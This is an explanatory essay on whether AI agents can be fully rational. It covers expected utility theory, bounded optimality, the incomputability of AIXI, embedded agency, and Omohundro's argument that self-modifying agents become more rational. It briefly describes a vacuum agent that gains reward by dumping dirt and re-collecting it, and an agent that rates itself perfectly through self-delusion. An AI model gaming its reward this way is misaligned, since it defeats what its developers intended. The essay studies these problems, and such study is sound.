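# Can artificial agents be fully rational, and do they stay rational when they rewrite themselves?

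## What does "fully rational" mean for an artificial agent?

A rational agent chooses the actions it can expect to serve its goals best. Economists and philosophers developed this idea to describe people and firms, and computer scientists later adopted it as the design target for artificial intelligence. Many arguments about how advanced AI would behave, including what it would do if it could rewrite its own program, assume that developers can build a fully rational agent, one that always takes the best action given its beliefs and goals. Whether any machine could be fully rational depends a good deal on what the term means, and researchers have used it in several ways.

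### Agents, programs and policies

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This includes a robot with cameras and motors, and software that receives keystrokes and writes files. It even includes a pocket calculator, though Russell and Norvig remark that calling it an agent hardly helps anyone understand calculators. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine treats agency as a matter of degree. His examples include a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, and a chess engine, which pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead.

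An agent's policy is a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions and observations. Russell and Norvig use the term "agent function" for much the same thing and picture it as a table with one row per history. For most agents, the table would be far too large to write down. The machine contains a program, which produces the policy. "Program" here means whatever fixes the agent's behaviour and can be changed, whether source code, the weights of a neural network, or stored instructions and memory. Two very different programs can produce the same policy, one by looking answers up and the other by calculating them. A policy can also be easy to describe even when no program on a given machine can produce it.

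Russell and Norvig's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It detects which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It sucks up any dirt it finds and otherwise moves to the other square. Whether this is rational depends on the measure of success, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it and what it has observed so far. If it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every move, the same agent does badly, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

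### Choosing by expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to a customer. The short route crosses a building site and takes one time step, while the long route follows the pavement and takes three. An intact delivery has a utility of 10, and a fall into a trench has a utility of −20. The robot estimates a 10% chance of falling on the short route and no chance on the long one. If delay doesn't reduce utility, the short route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 and the long route has 10, so the robot should take the long route.

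Delay usually does cost something. A discount factor is a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 the short route comes to 0.9 × 7 = 6.30 and the long route to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Small changes in patience or belief reverse the choice:

| Probability of a fall | γ | Short route | Long route | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 6.30 | 7.29 | Long |
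| 10% | 0.8 | 5.60 | 5.12 | Short |
| 5% | 0.9 | 7.65 | 7.29 | Short |

The building site may be identical in all three rows. A robot that takes the short route in the third row and falls was unlucky but still rational. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner. Rationality concerns expected performance, so it does not require omniscience, but it does require some effort to gather information. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking is irrational even if he has seen no truck, because looking was an available action that would have raised his expected performance.

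A fully rational agent always takes an action with the highest expected utility, however much computation that requires. Doyle (1987) described this ideal for AI researchers in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*. At each instant, the agent considers every possible action, weighs the likelihood and desirability of each consequence, and picks the best action. Doyle's agent can also apply this rule to its own beliefs, preferences and plans, which is close to self-modification.

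### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

It is not obvious that an agent's goals should take the form of numbers at all. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument in 1944. They started from preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
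- Transitivity: if the agent likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R.
- Continuity: if P is best, Q middling and R worst, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. If the robot's utility for no delivery is 0, the gamble that matches it is a two-thirds chance of an intact delivery and a one-third chance of the trench.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If the robot prefers the long route, it must still prefer it when both routes carry an equal chance that the customer cancels.

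Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility, *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ), where the *x*'s are the outcomes and the *p*'s their probabilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding five to each doesn't change which prospect ranks higher.

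This theorem proves less than people often think. The agent's preferences look as if it were maximising *u*, but its program need not calculate or store *u*. The theorem allows any consistent preferences, including a preference for dropping parcels into trenches. It takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs are sensible. It also covers preferences only at a single moment, so it doesn't rule out an agent that wants one thing today and the opposite tomorrow. Finally, the result holds only if the agent satisfies the axioms. Whether real agents do, or would come under pressure to do so because someone could otherwise take their money through a series of trades, is a separate question.

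Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes completeness as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", since an agent may have no view on how two options compare. Intransitive choices over time can be sensible for a foraging animal, because the food available now indicates what will soon appear or vanish. An agent that cares infinitely more about one thing than another violates continuity. An example is a robot that would accept no risk to a pedestrian, however tiny, to save any amount of time. People's choices have long been found to conflict with independence when they face risk or do not know the odds, and psychologists and economists have built several rival theories that drop the axiom.

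I think the most serious of these objections for machines is that thinking uses resources. The statistician Leonard Savage raised it in 1967 against the version of the theory that uses the agent's own probabilities. Someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π already knows enough to determine that digit, so the theory requires the bettor to act on the right answer, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the resources used in thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove, that any such theory would lead to paradox.

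### Three standards under one name

The term "fully rational" covers at least three different standards, and a machine can meet one but fail another. The standards are having coherent preferences, choosing the best action given one's beliefs, and making the best use of limited computation.

A robot that chooses the short route every morning may have perfectly coherent preferences, because some utility function, one that gives little weight to broken parcels, fits everything it does. But if its utilities and beliefs are those in the first row of the table, it is taking the wrong route. Judging whether an action is best requires specifying the utility function and beliefs beforehand, whereas coherence only requires that some utility function fit the agent's choices. Even the best action given an agent's beliefs can be terrible. In an example of Levine's, a drone sets a pizza down in traffic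 because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

Computation matters once an agent has more than two routes to choose from. A courier robot with 20 stops can order them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Checking them one by one, at a billion per second, would take about 77 years. Faster methods exist for this problem, but in general, finding the best action takes time, and the world keeps changing while the agent computes.

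The economist Herbert Simon made this the centre of his work in the 1950s. Economic theory assumed a decision-maker with complete information and unlimited power to optimise. Simon wanted to replace it with one limited to the information and computing capacity that organisms really have, and he called this bounded rationality. In his best-known proposal, satisficing, the agent sets an aspiration level, searches, and takes the first option that reaches it. The courier robot would accept the first ordering it finds that delivers every parcel by five o'clock.

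Satisficing describes many real decisions well, but it does not tell an engineer which program to write. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that Simon's approach sometimes yielded the best aspiration level while leaving the rest of the agent's design fixed. They separated several goals that a designer might have:

- A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. This is the fully rational agent defined above.
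- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality picks the best computations to run before each decision. That choice itself takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.
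- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run in the environments it will face.

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality differ in what the designer maximises over. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) defines perfect rationality by the formula *f*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*), which selects, from all policies *f*, the one with the highest value *V* in environment *E* under utility function *U*. The formula does not refer to a machine. Under bounded optimality, the designer searches only among programs that a particular machine can run, and scores each by the behaviour it actually produces, including any delay while it computes. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell explained the restriction by saying that the machine can do only so much computation before the world changes.

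Russell and Subramanian apply rationality to programs rather than actions, for the good reason that designers control programs. But the best program for a slow machine may well contain rules of thumb that give the wrong answer in some situations, because checking for those situations would reduce its performance more than the mistakes do. Its choices aren't guaranteed to be transitive either. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore be incoherent and fail to choose the best action, even though no better agent could have been built on the same hardware.

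### Rational by the wrong utility function

All of this takes the utility function as given, but whoever supplies it can get it wrong. Russell and Norvig imagine rewarding their vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent can maximise that score by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor. The agent does very well by the utility function it acts on, but the developers' intended utility function was different, because they wanted a clean floor.

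Better reasoning would not fix this problem. The floor will still be dirty even if the vacuum cleaner has coherent preferences, takes the best available actions and runs the most efficient program possible. If anything, a more competent optimiser would find the dumping trick sooner. Russell and Norvig recommend scoring an agent on what we want to be true of the environment, such as a clean floor at each time step, rather than on how we think the agent should behave. They also warn against scoring an agent by its own opinion of its performance, since it could then get a perfect score by deluding itself.

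### The standard model of AI

The expectation that developers will build rational agents comes from how the field defined its task. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the ends as settled. Antoine Arnauld added probabilities in the seventeenth century, Daniel Bernoulli added utility in the eighteenth, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later supplied the axioms. When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, its founders needed a notion of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking, but rationality became the prevailing standard, under which a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve the goals it has been given.

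Russell calls this the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." In reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that is meant to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. Similarly, control theorists minimise a specified cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise welfare.

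The standard model states what designers aim for and is no evidence that they have achieved it. According to Alex's reading notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, the textbook's fourth edition concedes that computing the exact best action is not always feasible in complex environments, and so allows for "limited rationality". Russell has also come to think that the model is the wrong one for the long run, because outside artificial settings such as a Go board there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly. The definition is sometimes quoted without these qualifications. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) opens with the textbook's sentence on what a rational agent should do, but the article is about commercial software agents, many of which run on language models that nobody has shown to meet that standard.

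*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, found no unified definition of a rational agent. Depending on the author, a rational decision may be the one closest to what a human would choose, the one with the best outcome, or a good one reached as fast as possible. The survey's list of Russell's goals also differs from the 1995 version by Russell and Subramanian, with Simon's bounded rationality in place of metalevel rationality.

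Whether an ordinary system counts as rational depends on the definition. Many reinforcement-learning systems explore by taking random actions during training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi class this as irrational by the standard of perfect rationality, because a random action often doesn't have the highest expected utility, even though exploration may lead to more reward in the end. They conclude that perfect rationality is an unrealistic goal in many environments and that bounded optimality is arguably the best framework, though it too is often hard to attain.

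## Can any program be fully rational?

A program may fall short of a standard because it runs out of time, or because no program could meet that standard even with unlimited time. In chess, time is the only obstacle, since a search of the whole game tree would find the best move. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that unlimited computing power does not make driving a car or surviving in the wild trivial, because it is a challenge even to define these problems properly. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so defining the best action requires specifying what the agent should believe before it has seen anything.

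### AIXI, an ideal agent for an unknown world

Marcus Hutter's proposed definition is an agent called AIXI. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a*ₖ and receives a percept *e*ₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₖ. Its utility is the sum of its rewards up to a final cycle *m*. AIXI then chooses

*a*ₖ = argmaxₐₖ Σₑₖ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) · ξ(*a*₁*e*₁ … *a*ₘ*e*ₘ)

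The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the weight AIXI gives to a complete history of actions and percepts. To find it, take every program that would output those percepts in response to those actions, and add up 2⁻ˡ for each, where *l* is the program's length in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and shorter programs count for more.
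- (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) is the reward still to come in that history.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum picks the best action for that point in the future.
- The argmax at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the delivery robot has seen. In the 10-bit program, the building site is firm ground, and in the 12-bit program, it has a hidden trench. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so the robot gives the trench a probability of 20%. With the earlier utilities of 10 for an intact delivery and −20 for a fall, the short route across the site has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 before any discount for delay, compared with 10 for the long route. If the robot crossed the site and fell, the 10-bit program would no longer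 fit the history and would drop out of the sum.

AIXI needs no knowledge of its environment beyond the assumption that some program could generate it. Its formula sums over infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which programs belong in the sum.

### Why AIXI cannot be computed

A program belongs in the sum only if it outputs the right percepts. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce the next percept, and others never produce it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell these apart. A computer could run all the programs in parallel and add each one to the total once it output the right percepts. The total would rise towards ξ, but nobody could tell how much was still missing.

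Hutter took some comfort from this, since a program could still produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's action, even if no one knew when it had done so. Mathematicians call a function with this property limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that with an infinite horizon, AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not even limit computable. One cause is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will do, but it is difficult to establish that they are tied, and the guesses may switch between them for ever. The other cause is that the original definition evaluates plans on the condition that the environment never stops producing percepts.

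Leike and Hutter addressed both problems by changing the definition of value and settling for an ε-optimiser, an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best attainable. This agent is limit computable, so a program can converge on its choices, though there is still no way to tell when the program has reached them. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal, because an ideal that no program can approach is useless as a guide to practical research.

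Hutter designed AIXI*tl* to produce an answer in limited time. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and a rating, which is meant to be a lower bound on the reward the program can expect. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to some length and keeps the programs whose ratings provably never exceed that reward. In each cycle, it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action with the highest rating.

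Each cycle takes time of order 2ˡ × *t*. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and each candidate gets one millisecond. There are 2¹⁰⁰ bit strings of that length, so a single action could take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The initial search through proofs takes longer still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. It would be better to have an agent that took only time *t* per cycle and was at least as good as every other agent with the same limit, but Hutter warned in his first paper on the subject, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, that such an agent may not exist.

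The guarantee also applies only to ratings that can be proved. By those ratings, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any candidate within its limits. But they leave out any program that acts well without a short proof to justify its actions, and Hutter concedes that such programs may exist.

### The choice of prior

The robot's 20% probability of a trench came from the lengths of two programs, which depend on the programming language. In another language, the program with the trench might take 17 bits while the other still took 10. The ratio would then be 128 to one, and the probability of a trench would be under 1%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route would be worth about 8.8 and the long route 7.29, so the robot would cross the site. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, would be different even though the site was the same.

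The choice of language matters little for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method of induction, from which Hutter took the weights, can predict any computable sequence of bits, and changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no similar guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing priors that cover every computable environment and still ruin the agent's performance.

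The indifference prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles. It uses a language in which every program begins with *m* extra bits, which can swap the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. For each program that rewards the short route, another of equal length rewards the long route. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

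The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For a computable policy, such as staying in the depot, the prior includes an added environment that matches the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. The added environment has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has a weight of ε/2. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that leaving the depot leads to hell, so leaving is worth less than 0.01 even if it has the maximum value under the ordinary mixture. AIXI therefore stays as long as staying is worth more than 0.01.

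Experience doesn't correct this belief. While the agent stays in the depot, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. The agent would have to leave to learn that it was wrong. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior averages 1/3, while guessing by coin flip would average 1/2, even though AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs.

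These results undercut the main reasons for calling AIXI optimal. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, because at the point where a rival first acts differently from it, some environment rewards the policy's action forever and punishes the rival's. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. But the average depends on a prior too. If the measure uses a different prior from AIXI's, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and under some priors doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

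Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but excluding such languages requires saying what a natural one is, which they found hard. One could require that each language translate into some reference language with few extra bits, and vice versa. The dogmatic language with ε = 0.01 meets half of this requirement, since it can run the reference language's programs with 7 extra bits. Someone would still have to choose the reference language. AIXI*tl* has a similar problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents it from taking any action.

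More exploration would help. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent makes extra exploratory moves, and the average gap between its value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero whatever its prior. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes will very probably be disastrous. The guarantee is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. An agent stuck in an inescapable trench may well satisfy it, because the agent is compared only with the best that anything could do from inside the trench.

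No design can remove an agent's dependence on prior beliefs altogether. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives reward forever or never. Action 0 is the good choice in one environment and action 1 in the other. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must risk complete failure in one of them, and which risk it takes depends on its prior. Requiring an agent to take the best action given its beliefs therefore constrains its behaviour very little until someone specifies which beliefs are reasonable.

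### Planning with a small, known model

Suppose the robot's designers avoid both difficulties by giving it a finite model of the town with sensible probabilities. The model covers 40 junctions, each clear or blocked, and the state of each junction depends directly on at most three others. Each junction needs at most eight probabilities, one for each combination of those three junctions' states, so the model needs at most 320 numbers. Computer scientists call such a model a belief network or Bayesian network.

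The robot sees that two junctions are blocked and needs the probability that the customer's street is clear. The direct method adds up the probabilities of every combination of blocked and clear junctions that fits what the robot has seen. Forty junctions have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and each further junction doubles the number. Cleverer methods exploit the network's structure and are fast on some networks, such as those whose connections form a tree. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also yield fast methods for a large class of other problems, including whether the courier with 20 stops has a tour below a given length. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

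A planner is worse off than this suggests, because inference is only one of its steps. It needs the probability of each outcome for each action, and then again for the actions that could follow. How hard planning is depends a good deal on what the agent can see, according to earlier theorems that Leike and Hutter collect in their work on computability:

- If the agent always sees the full state of the world, and the next state depends only on the present state and its action, planning is feasible in a time that grows moderately with the number of states. For the town, however, the number of states is itself 2⁴⁰.
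- If the agent sees only part of the state, finding out whether some policy exceeds a given expected value over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Researchers believe that this class contains problems harder than anything in NP.
- If it sees only part of the state and there is no limit on the number of steps, planning is undecidable, so no program solves every case.

Cooper's theorem rules out less than Turing's. It concerns the worst case, so particular towns may be easy. A program that checks all the combinations is slow, but it eventually gives the exact answer, so it can be calculatively rational, in Russell and Subramanian's sense, on a finite problem.

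AIXI's definition accounts for the number of observations an agent needs but not its computing time. Hutter illustrates this with an encrypted message. The public key and the encrypted text together determine the original, so AIXI could read it at once. A real computer would first have to find the key's prime factors, which would take impractically long.

### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare it to a man playing a video game. The game affects him only through the screen, he affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. A robot's computer, by contrast, is part of the world. It has less memory than the world has details, so in general it cannot store even one complete and accurate description of its surroundings. AIXI's hypotheses are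 all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so they do not include any world that contains AIXI.

Size causes problems, but so does a program's ability to contain a full copy of its own source code. Suppose a machine puts $100 behind one of two doors. It runs a copy of the agent's program to find out which door the agent will pick, then puts the money behind the other one. Any deterministic program the agent runs will therefore pick the empty door. The agent also can't predict its own choice correctly and then make the best choice given that prediction, because the best choice would make the prediction false.

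This is a diagonal argument, of the kind Turing used. The economist Ken Binmore used similar reasoning in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) against the assumption in game theory that perfectly rational players can always work out what other players will do. If the agent can toss a coin that the machine cannot predict, it escapes the problem and wins half the time. The argument rules out a program that correctly predicts every program, including itself, and always acts on those predictions.

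Self-knowledge can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to outwit the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* works through in detail, an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code. It looks for a proof of what would follow from each choice, takes the bill that the proof favours, and takes the $10 if it finds no proof. Consider this sentence:

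*If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.*

If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can verify all this about itself, so it can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever one can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, one can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

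Common fixes do not reliably work. If the agent uses probabilities and is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected utility of taking it requires dividing by zero. If the agent allows for a small chance that a hardware fault makes it take the $10, it may judge that option by the other problems the fault would cause. Occasional random choices do help an agent that faces similar problems many times, because it learns what the other bill is worth.

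It is easy to write a program that simply takes the $10. But the general rule "work out what each action would lead to and choose the best" has no agreed meaning for an agent that can also work out which action it will take.

The survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reports a broader argument that pursuing perfect rationality is futile because there will always be problems machines cannot solve. The argument rests on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. But an agent can act well without settling every question in mathematics. The robot needs to know which route to take, and undecidable statements matter to it only when its choice of action depends on one.

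### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality ranks programs instead of actions. As a formula, the best program for a machine *M* is

*p*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(Agent(*p*, *M*), *E*, *U*)

where Agent(*p*, *M*) is the behaviour that results when *M* runs the program *p*, and *V* is its expected value in the class of environments *E* under the utility function *U*. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and a finite list of scores always has a highest entry. A best program therefore exists.

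Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. It photographs each letter, tries to read the address and sends the letter to a bin. It can use several recognition procedures, and the more accurate ones are slower. Suppose there are three: A takes 0.2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, B takes 0.5 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and C takes 1 second and is right 98% of the time. If each letter drops into a bin after exactly 0.6 seconds, the best program runs B alone. Running A first would delay B's answer to 0.7 seconds, which is too late.

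Suppose instead that the letter drops at an unpredictable time, equally likely to be any moment between 0 and 2 seconds. The machine can run the procedures one after another and use the latest answer it has. If it has no answer yet, the letter is missorted. If the machine runs A and then B, there is a 25% chance that the letter drops between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, when only A has finished, and a 65% chance that it drops after B has also finished. The expected share of correctly sorted letters is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 73.5%.

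| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A alone | 54.0% |
| B alone | 67.5% |
| C alone | 49.0% |
| A, then B | 73.5% |
| B, then C | 69.5% |
| A, then B, then C | 74.7% |

On this machine, no other order of the three procedures has a higher expected score than the last program's. The program still missorts a quarter of the mail, and a faster machine would do better.

Bounded optimality avoids most of the obstacles in this section by judging programs from outside. The program need not compute its own expected utility, so it doesn't matter that doing so would be slow or impossible. In the five-and-ten problem, the program that always takes the $10 gets the highest score, and no one has to work out what would happen if it did something else. A prior is still needed, but the designer chooses it by specifying how likely each environment in *E* is.

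A single kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different programs, and in most realistic cases nobody knows how to find the best one. Russell, Subramanian and Ronald Parr proposed a weaker standard in 1993, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in every sufficiently complex environment. This makes it possible to build good agents from parts without eliminating every unnecessary step of computation, although a constant factor can be enormous, like the 2¹⁰⁰ in AIXI*tl*. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein, who finds bounded optimality hard to achieve in practice and prefers agents that decide while running how much to think about each problem.

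### Weaker standards that a program can meet

Another approach keeps the focus on the agent's beliefs and choices but sets a lower standard for them. Savage's bettor in the previous section was supposed to know a remote digit of π because it follows from what he already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their agent gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, as if the sentence were a share that pays 1 if it turns out to be true. The agent revises the prices each day while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. In Levine's short definition, the agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

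The agent might have to price an endless series of sentences, each saying that some very remote digit of π is a 7. If no fast method predicts these digits, about one sentence in ten will turn out true. If the agent kept pricing them at 0.30, a trader could sell one share of each, gaining 0.30 nine times out of ten and losing 0.70 otherwise, for an average profit of 0.20 per share. The total profit would grow without limit, which the definition forbids, so the prices must eventually move to about 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard, but the guarantee covers only the long run. A trader may still make a finite profit, so the prices can be badly wrong on any particular day.

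Logical induction covers beliefs but not how to act on them. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decision problems and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. To count as rational, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they predict. An agent that met the five-and-ten problem every day would sooner or later test the hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" and find that it is correct.

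Tests of this kind are cheap when a bad choice costs $5. But a delivery robot that tests whether it can cross a building site intact may be destroyed in the attempt. Agents that learn by repeated trials, such as BayesExp, have good guarantees only if they survive their mistakes.

### Which kind of full rationality is possible?

A program can be fully rational in the original sense if its problem is small and closed. For example, the vacuum cleaner in its two-square world needs only a few rules to be fully rational, as long as it loses no points for moving. As problems grow, computing the best action exactly soon becomes too slow to be practical. If the agent must be ready for every computable world, no program can always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A program can at best approach, in the limit, an ε-optimiser, an agent whose expected utility is within ε of the highest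 possible, and even that agent is only as sensible as its prior.

Bounded optimality is the version of rationality that applies to every real machine, because some program makes the best use of each machine's hardware in the environments its designers have specified. It supports weaker conclusions than the original definition. If developers somehow found that program, they would know that no other program for the same machine would do better on average, but not that any particular action it took was the best one available. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that the agent's actions are the best available.

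## Does pressure to avoid losses make capable agents rational?

Even if developers cannot write a fully rational program, a program that can change itself might become more rational without their help. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions and behave more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will appear unless designers counteract them.

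### Why an agent might repair itself

The argument starts from an agent that has some goal and picks actions likely to achieve it. Rewriting its own software is one such action, and the effects last. If the delivery robot speeds up its route planner today, every later delivery benefits. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions therefore has a reason to look for ways to improve its own software.

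Irrationality is an obvious target for improvement because it wastes resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Whichever of the three cities he is in, he would rather be in another, so he drives in circles, wasting time and fuel without improving his position by his own values. Other people can make this worse by charging him for each leg.

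Markets and natural selection already create pressure to remove such flaws, since rivals profit from them. But rivals can exploit only the flaws they have found, while a system that examines its own program could also look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects such a system to have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, named the general thesis that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, whether or not anyone wants them to. Self-modification is one way this could happen. Krueger was not convinced that the thesis applies to every system, because Omohundro's argument seems to assume an AI that is already fairly rational. A supervised learning algorithm, which learns to label examples, may never reach that level. An image classifier,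 for example, makes no plans that rewriting its own weights could serve.

A commenter on Krueger's post described how an agent could lose a flaw almost by accident when it writes a successor. In the example, an otherwise rational agent has a built-in certainty that 51 is prime, and no evidence can change its mind, although 51 is 3 × 17. The agent has no reason to build this belief into its successor, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor then factorises 51 correctly. But if the agent checks the successor's arithmetic before switching, it will mistake the correct answer for a bug. The commenter conceded that this agent is "almost rational" to begin with, and that agents whose behaviour is as untidy as a human's might not repair themselves in the same way.

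### A money pump in pounds

Economists and philosophers call a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences a money pump. Suppose an agent must have one of three vans, A, B or C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each of these preferences is strong enough that it would pay more than £1 to act on it. It starts with van C and £100. A trader who owns the other two vans makes three offers:

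| Trade | Agent gives | Agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and £1 | B | £99 |
| 2 | B and £1 | A | £98 |
| 3 | A and £1 | C | £97 |

The agent prefers what it gets in every trade, but it ends each round with the van it started with and £3 less. After 33 rounds it has van C and £1.

This agent considers each offer on its own, but looking ahead would save it from this particular trader. Suppose the agent knows the trader will make these three offers in order and leave at the first refusal. It would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves the agent with B, which it prefers to C. So the agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has paid £1 for B, and it prefers this outcome to what it had at the start.

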